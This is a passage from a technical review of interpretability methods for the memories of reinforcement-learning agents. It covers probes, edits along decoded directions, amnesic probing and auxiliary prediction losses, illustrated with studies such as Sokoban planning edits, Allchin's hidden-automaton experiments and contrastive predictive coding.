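4. **Probe untrained networks**, using several sets of random weights and several gains. An agent that beats its own initial weights has gained something from training. If a well-tuned reservoir still matches it, the memory contains the information, but the score isn't evidence of a code specific to the task. A tie also doesn't show that the agent ignores the information.
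5. **Test the dynamics** if the exact belief is available. A match in timing that reservoirs lack is evidence that training shaped how the memory changes. A mismatch may mean only that the memory holds more than the belief.

A probe can score low because it is too weak or because the agent's architecture can't store the fact. Allchin trained the same kind of GRU directly on the hidden states of the simple machines that the agents had to steer, and it learned them almost perfectly. Yet for 106 of 153 machines, linear probes on the reward-trained agents fell below the threshold for recovering the state. When small neural networks replaced the linear probes, 103 of those 106 stayed below it. Neither the architecture nor the linear form of the probe can explain most of these failures.

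## Changing the memory to see whether the agent uses it

An agent can pass all of these checks without using the decoded fact. For example, the unread-slots agent in the cue task stores all three cues but follows only the last. To detect such an agent, researchers have to use an *intervention*, which means changing the agent's memory and watching what it does.

### Editing along a decoded direction

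Researchers run the agent up to a chosen step and use a probe to decode a fact from its memory. They predict what an agent that used this fact would do if the fact were different. Next, they move the memory state along the probe's direction until the probe gives the other answer, leaving the network's weights and the observation unchanged. Finally, they compare the agent's actions with those in the same episode without the edit, and with those after random edits of equal size. They include the random edits because any large disturbance can change behaviour.

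For a linear probe with weights w and offset b, the edit is

m′ = m + αw

where α sets its strength. It raises the probe's score, w·m + b, by α‖w‖². To give the score a chosen value c, one sets

α = (c − w·m − b) / ‖w‖²

which is the smallest change to the memory that has this effect. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes edits that raise the score to a chosen value, and measures how often the agent's action changes accordingly.

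In the cue task, the score is the log-odds of "up". After three up-cues it is 4.16, and an edit to −4.16 changes the count agent's memory from 3 to −3, so the agent goes down. The same edit changes each of the slot agent's three slots from 1 to −1, and that agent goes down too. So does the unread-slots agent, because the edit also changes the one slot its policy reads. Changing only the first two slots would distinguish the slot agent from the unread-slots agent. The belief would then favour "down", so the slot agent would go down, but the unread-slots agent would still go up.

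### Removing a direction

Researchers can also delete a fact instead of reversing it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words. Removing a single direction w from a representation m gives

m′ = m − (w·m / ‖w‖²) w

and the old probe then gives every representation the same score. A new probe may still find the fact in another direction, so Elazar and colleagues kept fitting probes and removing their directions until no linear probe clearly beat the most common answer. They then passed what was left to the layer that predicts the word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

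The table gives accuracies in per cent. Before any removal, BERT's word predictions were about 94% accurate.

| Property | Most common answer | Probe | Words, property removed | Words, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Type of named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Probes could easily decode where phrases start, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it in earlier layers. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt performance.

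The random control matters most when many directions are deleted. To remove grammatical dependencies, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, which reduced word accuracy to 7.1%. Deleting 738 random directions reduced it to 12.3%, so most of the damage was not specific to dependencies.

Removal can also delete other facts correlated with the target. In the cue task, removing the probe's direction subtracts the average of the three slots from each slot. When all three cues agree, the last slot becomes zero and the unread-slots agent has to guess. Its success rate falls from 80% to 54.8%, although its policy never used the belief. Elazar and colleagues check for this problem by giving the true labels back and retraining the later layers. If accuracy doesn't recover, the removal took out more than the intended property.

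Deleting a fact from a network's memory tests whether the network needs it, but researchers can usually predict only that the network will do worse. If they edit the fact instead, they can predict a particular action, and general damage is less likely to explain why the agent takes it. In a recurrent agent, the next observation may also restore a deleted fact, so researchers may have to delete it again at every step.

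### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes and edits to test whether an agent trained with rewards makes plans. Their agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. It can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

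The agent was *model-free*, meaning it had no component designed to predict its environment. Its memory consisted of three recurrent layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board. The network updated this memory three times before each move, and Bush and colleagues call each update a tick. Training lasted 250 million steps.

They trained linear probes to predict two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The answer to either could also be "never". Each probe received only the 32 numbers for the square in question. For comparison, other probes received the observation of that square. Averaging the reported scores for the five possible answers gives these macro F1 scores:

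| Fact | Observation | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next step onto the square | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Next push of a box off the square | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The baseline is weak because the observation of one square contains little information about the route. The memory for that square also contains information from elsewhere on the board. When the probes received a 3-by-3 block of squares, the baseline scores doubled to 0.46 and 0.52, but the memory probes still scored at least 0.88. A nonlinear decoder given the whole board might do much better than either baseline, so the scores don't establish that the agent had made a plan.

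How the decoded facts changed over time is more informative. The facts, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network often replaced a short, unworkable route with a longer one that worked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the extra 15 ticks made the decoded routes better predictions of what it later did.

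They also designed levels in which the obvious first push would block a corridor that had another box at its far end. The agent solved at least half of these levels without waiting when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three steps of waiting to solve as many when it was 14 squares long. A search that worked backward from the far end would produce this pattern.

### Editing the plan

Bush and colleagues then tried to make the agent choose a worse route. They built 200 levels with a short and a long path to the boxes, and another 200 in which the agent could push one box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction to the memory of the first square on the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by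 the long route. As a control, they used vectors of similar size from untrained probes. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Layer edited | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: random | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Edits using the trained probes worked much better on average than edits using random vectors, but the random edits were surprisingly effective. Their success rates varied across the five sets of random vectors, with standard deviations of up to 38 points, so some sets must have worked quite often. Edits to the box's route worked best in layer 3, even though probes decoded box pushes best in layer 2.

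The edits that use "never" vectors may work for another reason. The agent never steps onto a wall, so the "never" vector may partly represent walls. Adding it to the short path might then make the agent treat the path as blocked, whatever it had planned. The edits were less successful without the "never" vectors, especially for the agent's own path.

Another experiment avoids this problem. The agent failed all 200 levels in which it could block a corridor, unless it had time to wait first. Bush and colleagues made only one change, adding the direction vector for stepping into the corridor at its entrance. In layer 2, this edit was highly successful at getting the agent to push the box out of the way and solve the level. The edit concerned a later step, but the agent changed its earlier moves to make that step possible. General disruption is unlikely to produce such an improvement.

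These experiments are strong evidence that the agent uses an internal plan, but they are not evidence of a belief about hidden state, because the whole board is visible and the rules are deterministic. The decoded facts are about the agent's own future moves and their effects, so there is no posterior over hidden states to compare them with. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with no recurrent memory.

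### Changing what the agent sees

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (October 2026), Naderi, Akherati and Chen changed the observations of an agent that had no memory. The agent had trained for 10 billion steps in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. It gathers materials, makes tools and tries to mine a diamond, which requires an iron pickaxe. The researchers recorded the output of the agent's *critic*, the network that estimates value during training.

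One experiment compared versions of 3,483 states from just before the agent mined a diamond. The versions of each state differed only in whether they included the diamond and whether they included the pickaxe. In 95.6% of cases, the critic gave the highest value to the version with both. If the critic had only associated diamonds with reward, the pickaxe should not have mattered in this way.

However, the version with both was always the original state, so a critic that gave lower values to any altered state would also have passed. An experiment with 10,000 pairs of early and late states makes this less likely. Naderi and colleagues swapped the agent's items within each pair. In 89.1% of pairs, both states had a lower value with the late items than with the early ones, so altering a late state by giving it the early items raised its value. The lower values for late items make sense because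 the game rewards each achievement only once, and an agent with many items has fewer rewards left to earn.

An advantage of editing an observation is that it can produce a situation the network might really encounter. But this method shows how the output depends on the input, not what the network stores, so the Crafter results can't show anything about a remembered diamond that is out of view. To test memory by editing observations, researchers would have to alter an earlier one, which could change everything the agent had computed from it. The critic's response is also not direct evidence about the policy, because the critic doesn't choose the agent's actions.

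In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), the researchers added a description of the true state to the text that language-model agents received. The beliefs decoded by a probe became more accurate, and the agents succeeded more often, so they could evidently use the information. But the text might have improved their actions without acting through the representation that the probe read. Text edits can also have much larger effects than internal ones. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), changing a model's written reasoning strongly redirected its preferences between actions, while editing an internal representation that predicted its decisiveness had much less effect.

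### Misleading failures and successes

An edit can fail even though the agent uses the fact, for example because the edit pushes the activations outside their normal range. When Bush and colleagues varied the strength of their edits, very weak and very strong edits worked less well than moderate ones. Editing more squares of the long route helped when the edits were weak but hurt when they were strong. Testing only one strength can therefore be misleading.

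The probe's direction may also differ from the one the policy uses, as Cao suspected when edits barely changed how an agent responded to its partner. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction that would make a language model answer correctly more often, and none worked consistently. One trained edit raised the reward during training, but in a small test on 12 new tasks it did no better than an equally large edit in a random direction.

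An edit can also fail because the agent's memory holds another copy of the fact. For example, if researchers edit only an LSTM's hidden vector, the cell vector still contains the old fact and may restore it at the next step. Removing every direction that a linear probe can find may also leave a nonlinear copy. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that the agent ignores the fact.

Successful edits can also mislead, especially if success means only that the action changed. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, tested a robot policy that had to return a block to the tray it came from. They built pairs of histories with different original trays but exactly the same present observation, then ran the policy from that observation with each memory. Both memories came from legitimate histories, so this method avoids the unnatural activations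 that an edit can create.

Switching the memory changed the action in all 64 pairs, but the policy moved towards the correct tray in only 73% of cases. It made the correct choice with both memories under all three random seeds in 20 pairs. In a second task, the robot had to swap two blocks using three trays. Switching the memory changed its movements in all 24 pairs but never changed which tray it chose.

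Looking only at the next action can also miss an effect. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the memory early in the first task, the robot's immediate movements didn't show which tray it would choose, but in all 24 trials it later went to the tray indicated by the replacement memory.

*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) studies language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning to keep notes in files. Erasing the notes lowered the agents' success rate by 14.1 percentage points, and substituting notes from another task lowered it by 11.5. The agents benefited from their notes, but these results don't show which facts they used or whether they revised them correctly.

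An edit can change the action exactly as predicted even if the edited quantity is not a probability. In the cue task, an agent that stores only the majority will also reverse its choice when someone flips that bit. Graded edits are more informative. An agent that has learned the version of the task with a guaranteed payment of 0.9 should look for the treasure when an edit sets the probability of "up" to 0.985, but take the payment when an edit sets it to 0.8.

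### Letting the agent update after an edit

A stronger test examines what the agent does with new evidence after the edit:

1. Edit the memory once, so that the probe returns a chosen belief that a different history could have produced.
2. Give the agent further observations without editing its memory again.
3. Run the belief filter from the chosen belief, using the same actions and observations.
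4. Check whether the agent's later actions are the best ones under the filter's belief.

The best action for each observation should differ between the edited and original beliefs. The beliefs should also vary in confidence, because a single piece of contrary evidence should overturn a weak belief but not a strong one. The controls are the unedited run and random edits of equal size.

In the cue task, an edit to the agent's memory after two up-cues could set the probability of "up" to 0.059 or 0.5. A third up-cue should then raise it to 0.2 or 0.8 respectively, so the agent should go down in the first case and up in the second. The count agent and the slot agent would pass this test, but the unread-slots agent would go up both times.

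Passing this test would show that the agent combines the edited information with new evidence as Bayes' rule requires and acts on the result. The agent might still not compute each belief from the previous one, since the slot agent passes too. Failing would be harder to interpret, because the edit might have missed a second copy of the belief. Researchers could reduce this risk by replacing the whole memory with one from another history for which the belief is known, as Zhang and colleagues did with their robot policies.

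Even if the board were hidden, the Sokoban experiments couldn't serve as this test, because Bush and colleagues repeated their edits for as long as the agent might return to its old plan. The network therefore didn't have to maintain the new plan by itself. In the memory transplant by Wijmans and colleagues, the follower did continue from the copied memory, but it was a separately trained agent.

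Nobody seems to have published a full run of the test on a reward-trained agent in a partially observed task. Mikulik and colleagues came close when they loaded the optimal agent's translated states into their bandit-playing LSTMs. Their formal definition of one agent simulating another requires the translated states to keep matching as new inputs arrive, but they checked the match one step at a time and don't describe letting the LSTM continue playing from an implanted state.

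Their setup would suit the full test well, because the exact belief and the best action are known at every step. For example, one could implant the belief that the left machine has paid out five times in six tries, then feed the LSTM a series of losses on that machine. If the LSTM acts on this belief and updates it correctly, it should switch to the other machine after about as many losses as the optimal agent would.

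## Reward without the state, and the state without reward

Most of the agents that researchers have probed were good at their tasks. Measuring how often high reward or knowledge of the hidden state occurs without the other also requires agents that have only one of them or neither. Allchin designed an experiment to produce all four combinations. The agents had to steer small machines whose states they never saw. The machines are simple enough that the best achievable reward and the true state are known exactly.

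### The hidden automaton

The machines are *finite automata*. An automaton has a fixed set of states, some of which are accepting. It reads one symbol at a time, and a table gives the next state for each state and symbol. In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1, the states are "even" and "odd", each 1 switches the state, and "even" is accepting. In the mod_k tasks, the symbols form a binary number, the state is its remainder after division by k, and a remainder of zero is accepting.

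At each step, the agent chooses the automaton's input symbol with probability 0.5, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees every symbol, whose turn it is and how many steps are left. Its only reward is a 1 at the end of the episode if the automaton is in an accepting state. Training episodes lasted 4 to 32 steps, and the main agent was a GRU with 128 units.

### The best achievable reward

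Let V(q, r) be the probability of success from state q with r steps left if the agent plays perfectly. Write c for the probability that the agent controls a step and δ(q, a) for the state that follows q after symbol a. One can calculate V by working backwards from the end:

V(q, 0) = 1 if q is accepting, and 0 otherwise

V(q, r) = c × max_a V(δ(q, a), r−1) + (1−c) × average_a V(δ(q, a), r−1)

In parity with one step left, an agent in control can always finish on "even", by choosing 0 from "even" or 1 from "odd". A random symbol succeeds half the time. From either state,

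V = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

With two steps left, both possible next states are worth 0.75, so V is again 0.75, and the same holds for any number of steps left. Only the last action matters, but to choose it correctly the agent must know the parity of everything before it.

In mod_3, an agent also has to plan, because a remainder of 2 can only become 1 or 2 at the next step. An agent with a remainder of 2 and one step left can no longer reach 0.

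Allchin divides an agent's success rate by the best achievable one, so an optimal agent scores 1. Random play still scores 0.48 in mod_3 and 0.67 in parity, where it succeeds half the time and the best achievable rate is 0.75.

### Two ways to fail

The second measurement is a linear probe for the automaton's state, fitted to the agent's own episodes. The *probe gap* is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. The third measurement is how well the same network can learn to identify the true state when researchers train it directly on that state. A GRU trained this way identified the state perfectly, even in episodes four times as long as those in training. A transformer scored only 0.54 on parity in the longer episodes, so a failed probe on a transformer might be due to the architecture.

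The three measurements distinguish two kinds of failure, either of which could explain low reward. In a *perception gap*, the network could represent the state, but the probe can't decode it from the trained agent's memory. In a *planning gap*, the probe can decode the state, but the agent still earns too little reward.

### Weak and strong optimisers

Allchin first compared two training algorithms, A2C and PPO. A2C makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. PPO does the same but reuses each batch of episodes several times and limits how much the policy changes. Allchin combined each algorithm with two ways of assigning credit. One credits every action with the full final reward, and the other discounts the reward for earlier actions. The table shows averages over five training runs.

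| Training | Parity: reward | Parity: probe gap | Mod_3: reward | Mod_3: probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
| A2C, full credit | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| A2C, discounted | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| PPO, full credit | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| PPO, discounted | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

With full credit, A2C's reward and probe results both stayed at chance. PPO raised them together, though its results varied a lot between runs. With five times as much training, A2C reached a reward of 0.95 and a probe gap of 0.34 on mod_3, but both measures stayed at chance on parity.

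On the parity task, high reward and knowledge of the state almost always go together. If an agent picks the right symbol with probability p when it controls the last step, its success rate is 0.25 + 0.5p. The discounted PPO agents' score of 0.80 corresponds to a success rate of 0.60, so p was 0.70. An agent that knew nothing about the parity would have a p of about 0.5. If the reward had been near-optimal and the probe had still failed, it would have been natural to conclude that the probe had missed something.

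On the smaller counters, mod_2 and mod_3, PPO agents trained only on reward reached most of the probe gap of agents also trained to predict the state, but on the larger mod_11 counter they reached 31% of it.

### Automata that never merge states

An automaton's size doesn't fully explain its difficulty. Parity has only two states and is hard, while an automaton that forbids three zeros in a row has four and is easy. Allchin found that a better predictor is whether the automaton is a *permutation automaton*, in which no symbol leads from two different states to the same state. Parity and mod_k for odd k are both permutation automata. In these automata, an early symbol's effect on the state never disappears, so the agent has to keep a running count. When symbols merge states, the agent can often work out the state from the last few symbols.

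To test this predictor, Allchin generated 153 random automata with three to seven states and classified them before training any agents. Allchin counted a recovery score below 0.5 as a perception gap, meaning that the agent failed to encode the state. Agents showed this gap in 86 of the 103 permutation automata (83%) and 20 of the 50 others (40%). With thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, the figure for permutation automata stayed between 75% and 87%.

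These rates don't show how common the problem is in practice. Allchin deliberately included many automata of the kind expected to be hardest, though only about 1% of suitable random automata are of that kind. The automata extracted from seven real process logs, including logs of loan applications and hospital billing, all merged states, and agents learned all of them.

Only 2 of the 106 perception gaps came with near-optimal reward. A probe can also fail because its targets include distinctions that make no difference to good play, so Allchin grouped states that always had the same value and the same best actions, and probed for the groups instead. This didn't change the classification of any automaton.

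An agent can earn high reward without tracking the full state when a short memory is nearly enough. For a version of mod_7 with eight steps and 80% agent control, Allchin calculated the best possible reward for agents that remember only the latest symbols. Remembering one symbol is enough for 71% of the optimal reward, and remembering four is enough for 96%. A reward of 0.9 on this task would therefore be poor evidence that an agent tracks the remainder.

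### Credit for early actions

Allchin suggests the cause is that random later symbols erase the credit due to early actions. Suppose an agent chooses a symbol in the parity task and the environment later picks one at random. Even and odd are then equally likely whatever the agent chose, so its choice doesn't change the chance of reward unless it reacts to later symbols.

More generally, an action's average contribution to the training signal is limited by d, the difference in success probability between the best and worst symbols it could choose. In a permutation automaton with n states, if k of the later symbols are random,

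d ≤ 2 √n σ^k

where σ is the factor by which one random symbol shrinks differences between states. For parity, σ is 0. For mod_5, it is about 0.81, so ten random symbols reduce the bound to 12% of its starting value. The derivation assumes that the agent's later actions don't depend on the symbols it sees, which is roughly true at the start of training.

This explanation is incomplete for parity. Early actions make no difference to a perfect agent there, so it loses nothing if they get no credit. The agent has to learn to remember early symbols, and its final action could train it to do so, because no later symbol erases that action's effect. The uncredited early actions still make learning harder by adding noise. Allchin acknowledges that late actions can train the memory, and presents the mechanism as a possible explanation, not as proof that learning is impossible. The mechanism also doesn't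 explain most of the 20 perception gaps in other automata, where early actions keep their effect on the outcome.

In another experiment, Allchin rewarded each step according to how much it changed the automaton's value under perfect play. This raised the probe gap to 0.30 on parity and 0.35 on mod_3. The mod_3 result fits the explanation well, but the parity result is puzzling because the even and odd states have the same value until the last step. If the extra reward used the values calculated above, it can't have helped on parity by crediting early actions.

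### Extra training objectives

Allchin also tested auxiliary losses. Training the network to predict the true state helped little when PPO already recovered the state, but helped more with A2C or larger counters. Training it to predict the symbol emitted at the current step, which requires no access to the true state, didn't help on parity or mod_3 and sometimes lowered the reward.

Another loss trained the network to predict an extra observation before seeing it. At each step, this observation was a symbol that identified the automaton's state with probability β and was otherwise random. The table gives results for mod_5. In a separate test, Allchin added a "hold" symbol that leaves the state unchanged.

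| Version of mod_5 | Reward | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard task | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| With a hold symbol | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Extra symbol always random, with prediction loss | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Extra symbol with β = 0.1, no prediction loss | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Extra symbol with β = 0.1, with prediction loss | 0.93 | 0.47 |

Most of the improvement came from the additional information, not the loss. The loss mattered more in episodes longer than those in training, where it raised the reward from 0.61 to 0.80. The agents had a probe gap of 0.47, matching agents trained to predict the true state. Predicting pure noise didn't help, so the benefit depends on what the network has to predict.

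*Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) also found that prediction can produce a state that a linear classifier can read. A classifier fitted to the predictor network's memory recovered an automaton's state with over 99.5% accuracy in two tasks with a simulated four-legged robot. In a grid world that required counting, accuracy averaged 94.1% but varied widely.

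### Editing the decoded state

To test whether agents used the state, Allchin moved the memory state along the probe's direction and checked whether the agent's preferred action changed as the automaton's table predicted. In seven agents that had learned the state with an auxiliary loss, these edits succeeded at rates between 0.32 and 0.68, compared with 0.00 to 0.21 for random edits of the same size. Results were mixed for agents trained on reward alone.

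The edits are therefore good evidence that a policy can learn to use a state that an auxiliary loss has put into the memory, but weaker evidence about what agents learn to use from reward. The timing of an edit also matters. In parity, changing the decoded state changes the best action only at the last step, so an edit at any earlier step could have no effect even on a perfect agent.

### A readable state with poor reward

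On one task, the probe gap was 0.62 but the agent earned only 0.41 of the best achievable reward. The probe recovered the state in 47 of the random automata, and in 21 of these the agent's reward was below 0.85. The count of 21 depends heavily on the reward cutoff, falling to 15 at 0.80 and rising to 31 at 0.90.

A planning gap doesn't always mean that the agent failed to act on the state. One task that Allchin puts in this category requires the last three symbols to be 1, 0, 1. The best policy is to choose 1, 0 and 1 on the last three steps whenever the agent has control, so the agent only needs to know how many steps are left. This policy succeeds with probability 0.75³, or about 0.42. An agent that does badly here has failed to use the number of steps left, and knowing the automaton's state wouldn't help it. The state is also easy to decode, because it depends only on the last few symbols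 and even untrained recurrent networks retain recent inputs. Probing an untrained network would show how much of the probe gap is due to training.

A language model provided a clearer case of losing reward while keeping the state. Allchin trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO on the eight-step version of mod_7 in six runs. In five of them, reward rose close to the optimum, and in four of those it then collapsed below that of random play. One collapsed model earned only 0.06 of the optimal reward, but a linear probe still identified the remainder with a balanced accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.14 to 0.20 for chance. But the same probe had scored 0.87 on the model before any training on the task. So the model had not learned this state from reward, and a high probe score was weak evidence of how well it would play.

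### Adding real uncertainty

The study has a single author and uses small automata, with at most 20 states. Its more basic limit for research on beliefs is that the history always determines the hidden state exactly, so the correct belief gives one state a probability of 1. The study can show whether an agent keeps a running count, but not whether the agent represents how uncertain that count is. Allchin says explicitly that the study doesn't test belief tracking.

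A small change would add uncertainty to mod_5: the agent wouldn't know the starting state and would receive the extra symbol with β = 0.1, with one possible symbol for each state. The symbol for the true state would appear with probability 0.28 and each of the others with probability 0.18, so each observation would multiply the odds of the corresponding state, relative to any other state, by 1.56. The agent would have to combine many weak clues while the state kept changing, and the backward induction would run over beliefs instead of states.

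Permutation automata were the hardest kind for Allchin's agents, but their belief update would be especially simple in this version. Each visible symbol only rearranges the states, so by Zhao and colleagues' result, a linear filter whose update depends on the symbol could track the logarithms of the unnormalised belief exactly. When an automaton merges states, no linear update of these logarithms would be exact in general. If agents still did worse on permutation automata, the complexity of the update couldn't be the reason.

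Nobody seems to have published such a version, but Kuo and colleagues come close, because they compared both return and memory with the Bayesian optimum. Their tiger task also makes the degree of certainty matter. The reward is 10 for finding the treasure, −100 for finding the tiger and −1 for listening, so opening a door has a positive expected reward only if the probability of treasure behind it is above 10/11, or about 0.91. In one version the tiger can move, so old evidence gradually becomes less useful. But they used six types of task instead of a large sample of random ones, so their study can't show which features of an environment predict failure.

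To isolate the problem of acting on a belief, Gupta and colleagues gave the policy the exact belief through an encoder, which compresses it into a fixed set of features. In their Odd–Even task, the agent must name a hidden whole number between 1 and 50. Each observation is a noisy reading that is odd if the hidden number is odd and even if it is even, so the belief covers only every second number. When reward alone trained the encoder and policy, no version named the number correctly more than 57% of the time. When the researchers first trained the encoder to output the probability of each number and then froze it, three different designs reached 87%. Every agent received the full belief, so the weaker ones failed to extract what they needed from it.

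Training an encoder to predict a hidden fact can also make an agent perform worse. In two tasks where a simulated four-legged robot had to find a moving target, Gupta and colleagues trained encoders to predict the target's position. This generally worked no better than training on reward alone, and sometimes lowered the success rate. A single predicted position discards the uncertainty that the robot needs to decide where to search.

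## Training agents to predict the hidden state

Agents trained only on reward often don't store the hidden state in memory, as Allchin found with the larger counting tasks. Engineers can train agents to store it more directly by also having them predict facts about their environment. This helps agents in some tasks, makes no difference in others and sometimes lowers their reward. It also changes what researchers can conclude from a successful probe.

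### Adding a prediction loss

An agent's policy reads its memory state to choose actions. An *auxiliary loss* requires a second output, called a prediction head, which reads the same memory state and predicts something else. Training then minimises

total loss = reward loss + λ × prediction loss

where λ sets the weight of the prediction. Both terms send gradients into the weights that update the memory, so training pushes the memory to hold what the head needs as well as what the policy needs. A probe is the same kind of decoder, except that its gradient stops before it reaches the memory. Engineers can discard the head after training, because the policy doesn't need its output.

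The head can predict future observations, which requires only information the agent already receives. It can also learn to pick out the real future observation from random ones, which researchers call contrastive prediction. In a simulator, it can predict the hidden state itself. The hidden state is *privileged information*, available during training but not deployment.

### How one true state can teach a belief

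A simulator provides the true hidden state of each episode, but not the belief. A head trained to predict the true state can still learn to output the belief if the loss is right.

Take all the episodes with the same history. Let p(s) be the exact belief and q(s) the head's prediction. The cross-entropy loss in one episode is −log q(s) for the true state s, and its average over these episodes is

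−Σ_s p(s) log q(s) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the uncertainty in the belief, which no prediction can remove. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the average loss is lowest only when the prediction equals the belief. In the cue task, the treasure is up in 80% of episodes that begin with an up-cue. Predicting 0.8 gives an average loss of 0.722 bits, compared with 0.924 bits for an overconfident 0.95 and 1 bit for an uninformative 0.5.

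In each episode, the gradient update raises the head's score for the true state and lowers its scores for the others. Averaged over episodes, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score for state s is q(s) − p(s), where q is the head's output and p is the belief. This average is zero for every state only when the head outputs the belief.

The prediction loss also affects which histories the memory distinguishes. If two histories lead to the same memory state, the head makes the same prediction after both. In the cue task, a head that reads the exact count has a lower log loss than one that reads only the majority, as shown above. An agent that only has to choose a direction gains no reward from remembering the exact count, but doing so still lowers the prediction loss.

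However, the loss doesn't determine the format of the memory. It can also produce a memory like the slot agent's, in which the cues stay separate and the head adds them up.

Squared error gives a weaker guarantee. For a numerical target s and a prediction ŝ, its average is

average of (s − ŝ)² = variance of s + (mean of s − ŝ)²

The best prediction is therefore the mean of the belief. If a target is equally likely to be 10 metres to the left or right, the head should predict 0, just as it should for a target that is certainly straight ahead. But if the head is trained to predict a list with a 1 for the true state and 0 for every other state, its best prediction is the belief itself.

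Separate heads for separate facts learn the probabilities of each fact alone, called *marginals*, but not the joint distribution, which also captures how the facts depend on each other. Suppose there are two rooms, and the agent has seen a sign showing that the key and the exit are in different rooms, but not which is in which. A head for the key and a head for the exit would each correctly give 50% to each room. Multiplying their outputs would give 25% to each of the four combinations, although two of them are impossible. A single head with one output per combination would learn the joint distribution, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of facts.

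The memory may still hold the connection. If the agent later sees the key on the left, the exit head should immediately switch its prediction to the right, which it can do only if the memory has kept the information from the sign. Training the heads at every step of an episode can therefore train the memory to store connections that no head outputs.

These results describe the best possible solution, given enough data and a flexible enough network. A trained network may fall well short of it.

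### Contrastive prediction

Guo and colleagues' 2018 comparison, introduced above for its probes, was an early test of how different prediction losses shape a memory. Their networks received no reward. The simplest loss required the network to predict the next video frame from its memory and the agent's action. The others were forms of *contrastive predictive coding* (CPC), including a new version called CPC|Action, which works as follows:

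1. A GRU reads the observations and actions so far and produces the memory state.
2. The algorithm picks a random number of steps k, up to a maximum of 30.
3. A second GRU starts from that memory state and reads the next k actions, but no observations.
4. A classifier receives the second GRU's output along with an observation. It learns to answer "yes" for the real observation k steps later and "no" for one drawn at random from the training batch.
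5. The gradients pass back through both GRUs and so train the memory.

With one real observation for every random one, the best possible classifier says "yes" with probability

P(o | history, actions) / [P(o | history, actions) + P(o)]

where P(o) is how often the observation o occurs overall. If an observation occurs on 10% of all steps but has a 60% chance of occurring after this history, the answer should be 0.6/0.7, or 0.86. The classifier thus has to learn how the history changes the odds of each observation, which depends on the belief. It never has to generate an image, which makes it cheaper to train than a network that does.

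The table gives the losses of Guo and colleagues' decoders for position and heading in four 3D environments, where lower is better.

| Environment | Next frame | CPC\|Action, 1 step | CPC\|Action, up to 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room, objects in fixed places | 0.118 | 0.689 | 0.240 |
| Room, objects in random places | 0.517 | 2.274 | 0.689 |
| Maze | 0.178 | 0.638 | 0.182 |
| Natural terrain | 1.831 | 3.348 | 1.589 |

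Looking further ahead made contrastive prediction much better in every environment. With a horizon of one step, the classifier can probably use a few obvious details to reject most random observations, so the memory doesn't need to store an accurate position. Next-frame prediction was the best or nearly the best method in the visually simple environments, while the long-range version of CPC|Action did best in the terrain. Each result comes from only two training runs, so the small differences mean little.

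The decoders also recovered uncertainty about position. When the agent was in one of the two parallel hallways, the decoded probability was spread over both until the agent could see out of the end of one.

None of these losses made the memory encode where randomly placed objects were. Guo and colleagues suspected that the objects had too little effect on later observations, so they built two versions of a small room, one where the objects did nothing and one where touching an object sent the agent back to its starting point. With CPC|Action, the loss for decoding the objects' positions was 0.164 in the first version and 0.086 in the second. Being sent back also changes where the agent spends its time, which could itself affect the loss. But in the first version, the memory lost an object's position as soon as the agent turned away, while in the second, the memory retained it. In the second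 version, the positions decoded for an object the agent hadn't yet seen also excluded places where the agent had already looked.

A prediction loss therefore encourages an agent to represent facts that affect its future observations, whereas a reward loss encourages it to represent those that affect which action it should take. If the reward is too sparse, the agent can fail to learn a fact that matters for the task but rarely affects its observations, with either loss.

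### Looking further ahead

In theory, predicting the next frame should be enough. A network that always gives the correct probabilities for the next observation can chain these predictions to get the probability of any longer sequence, so its memory must contain everything relevant to the future.

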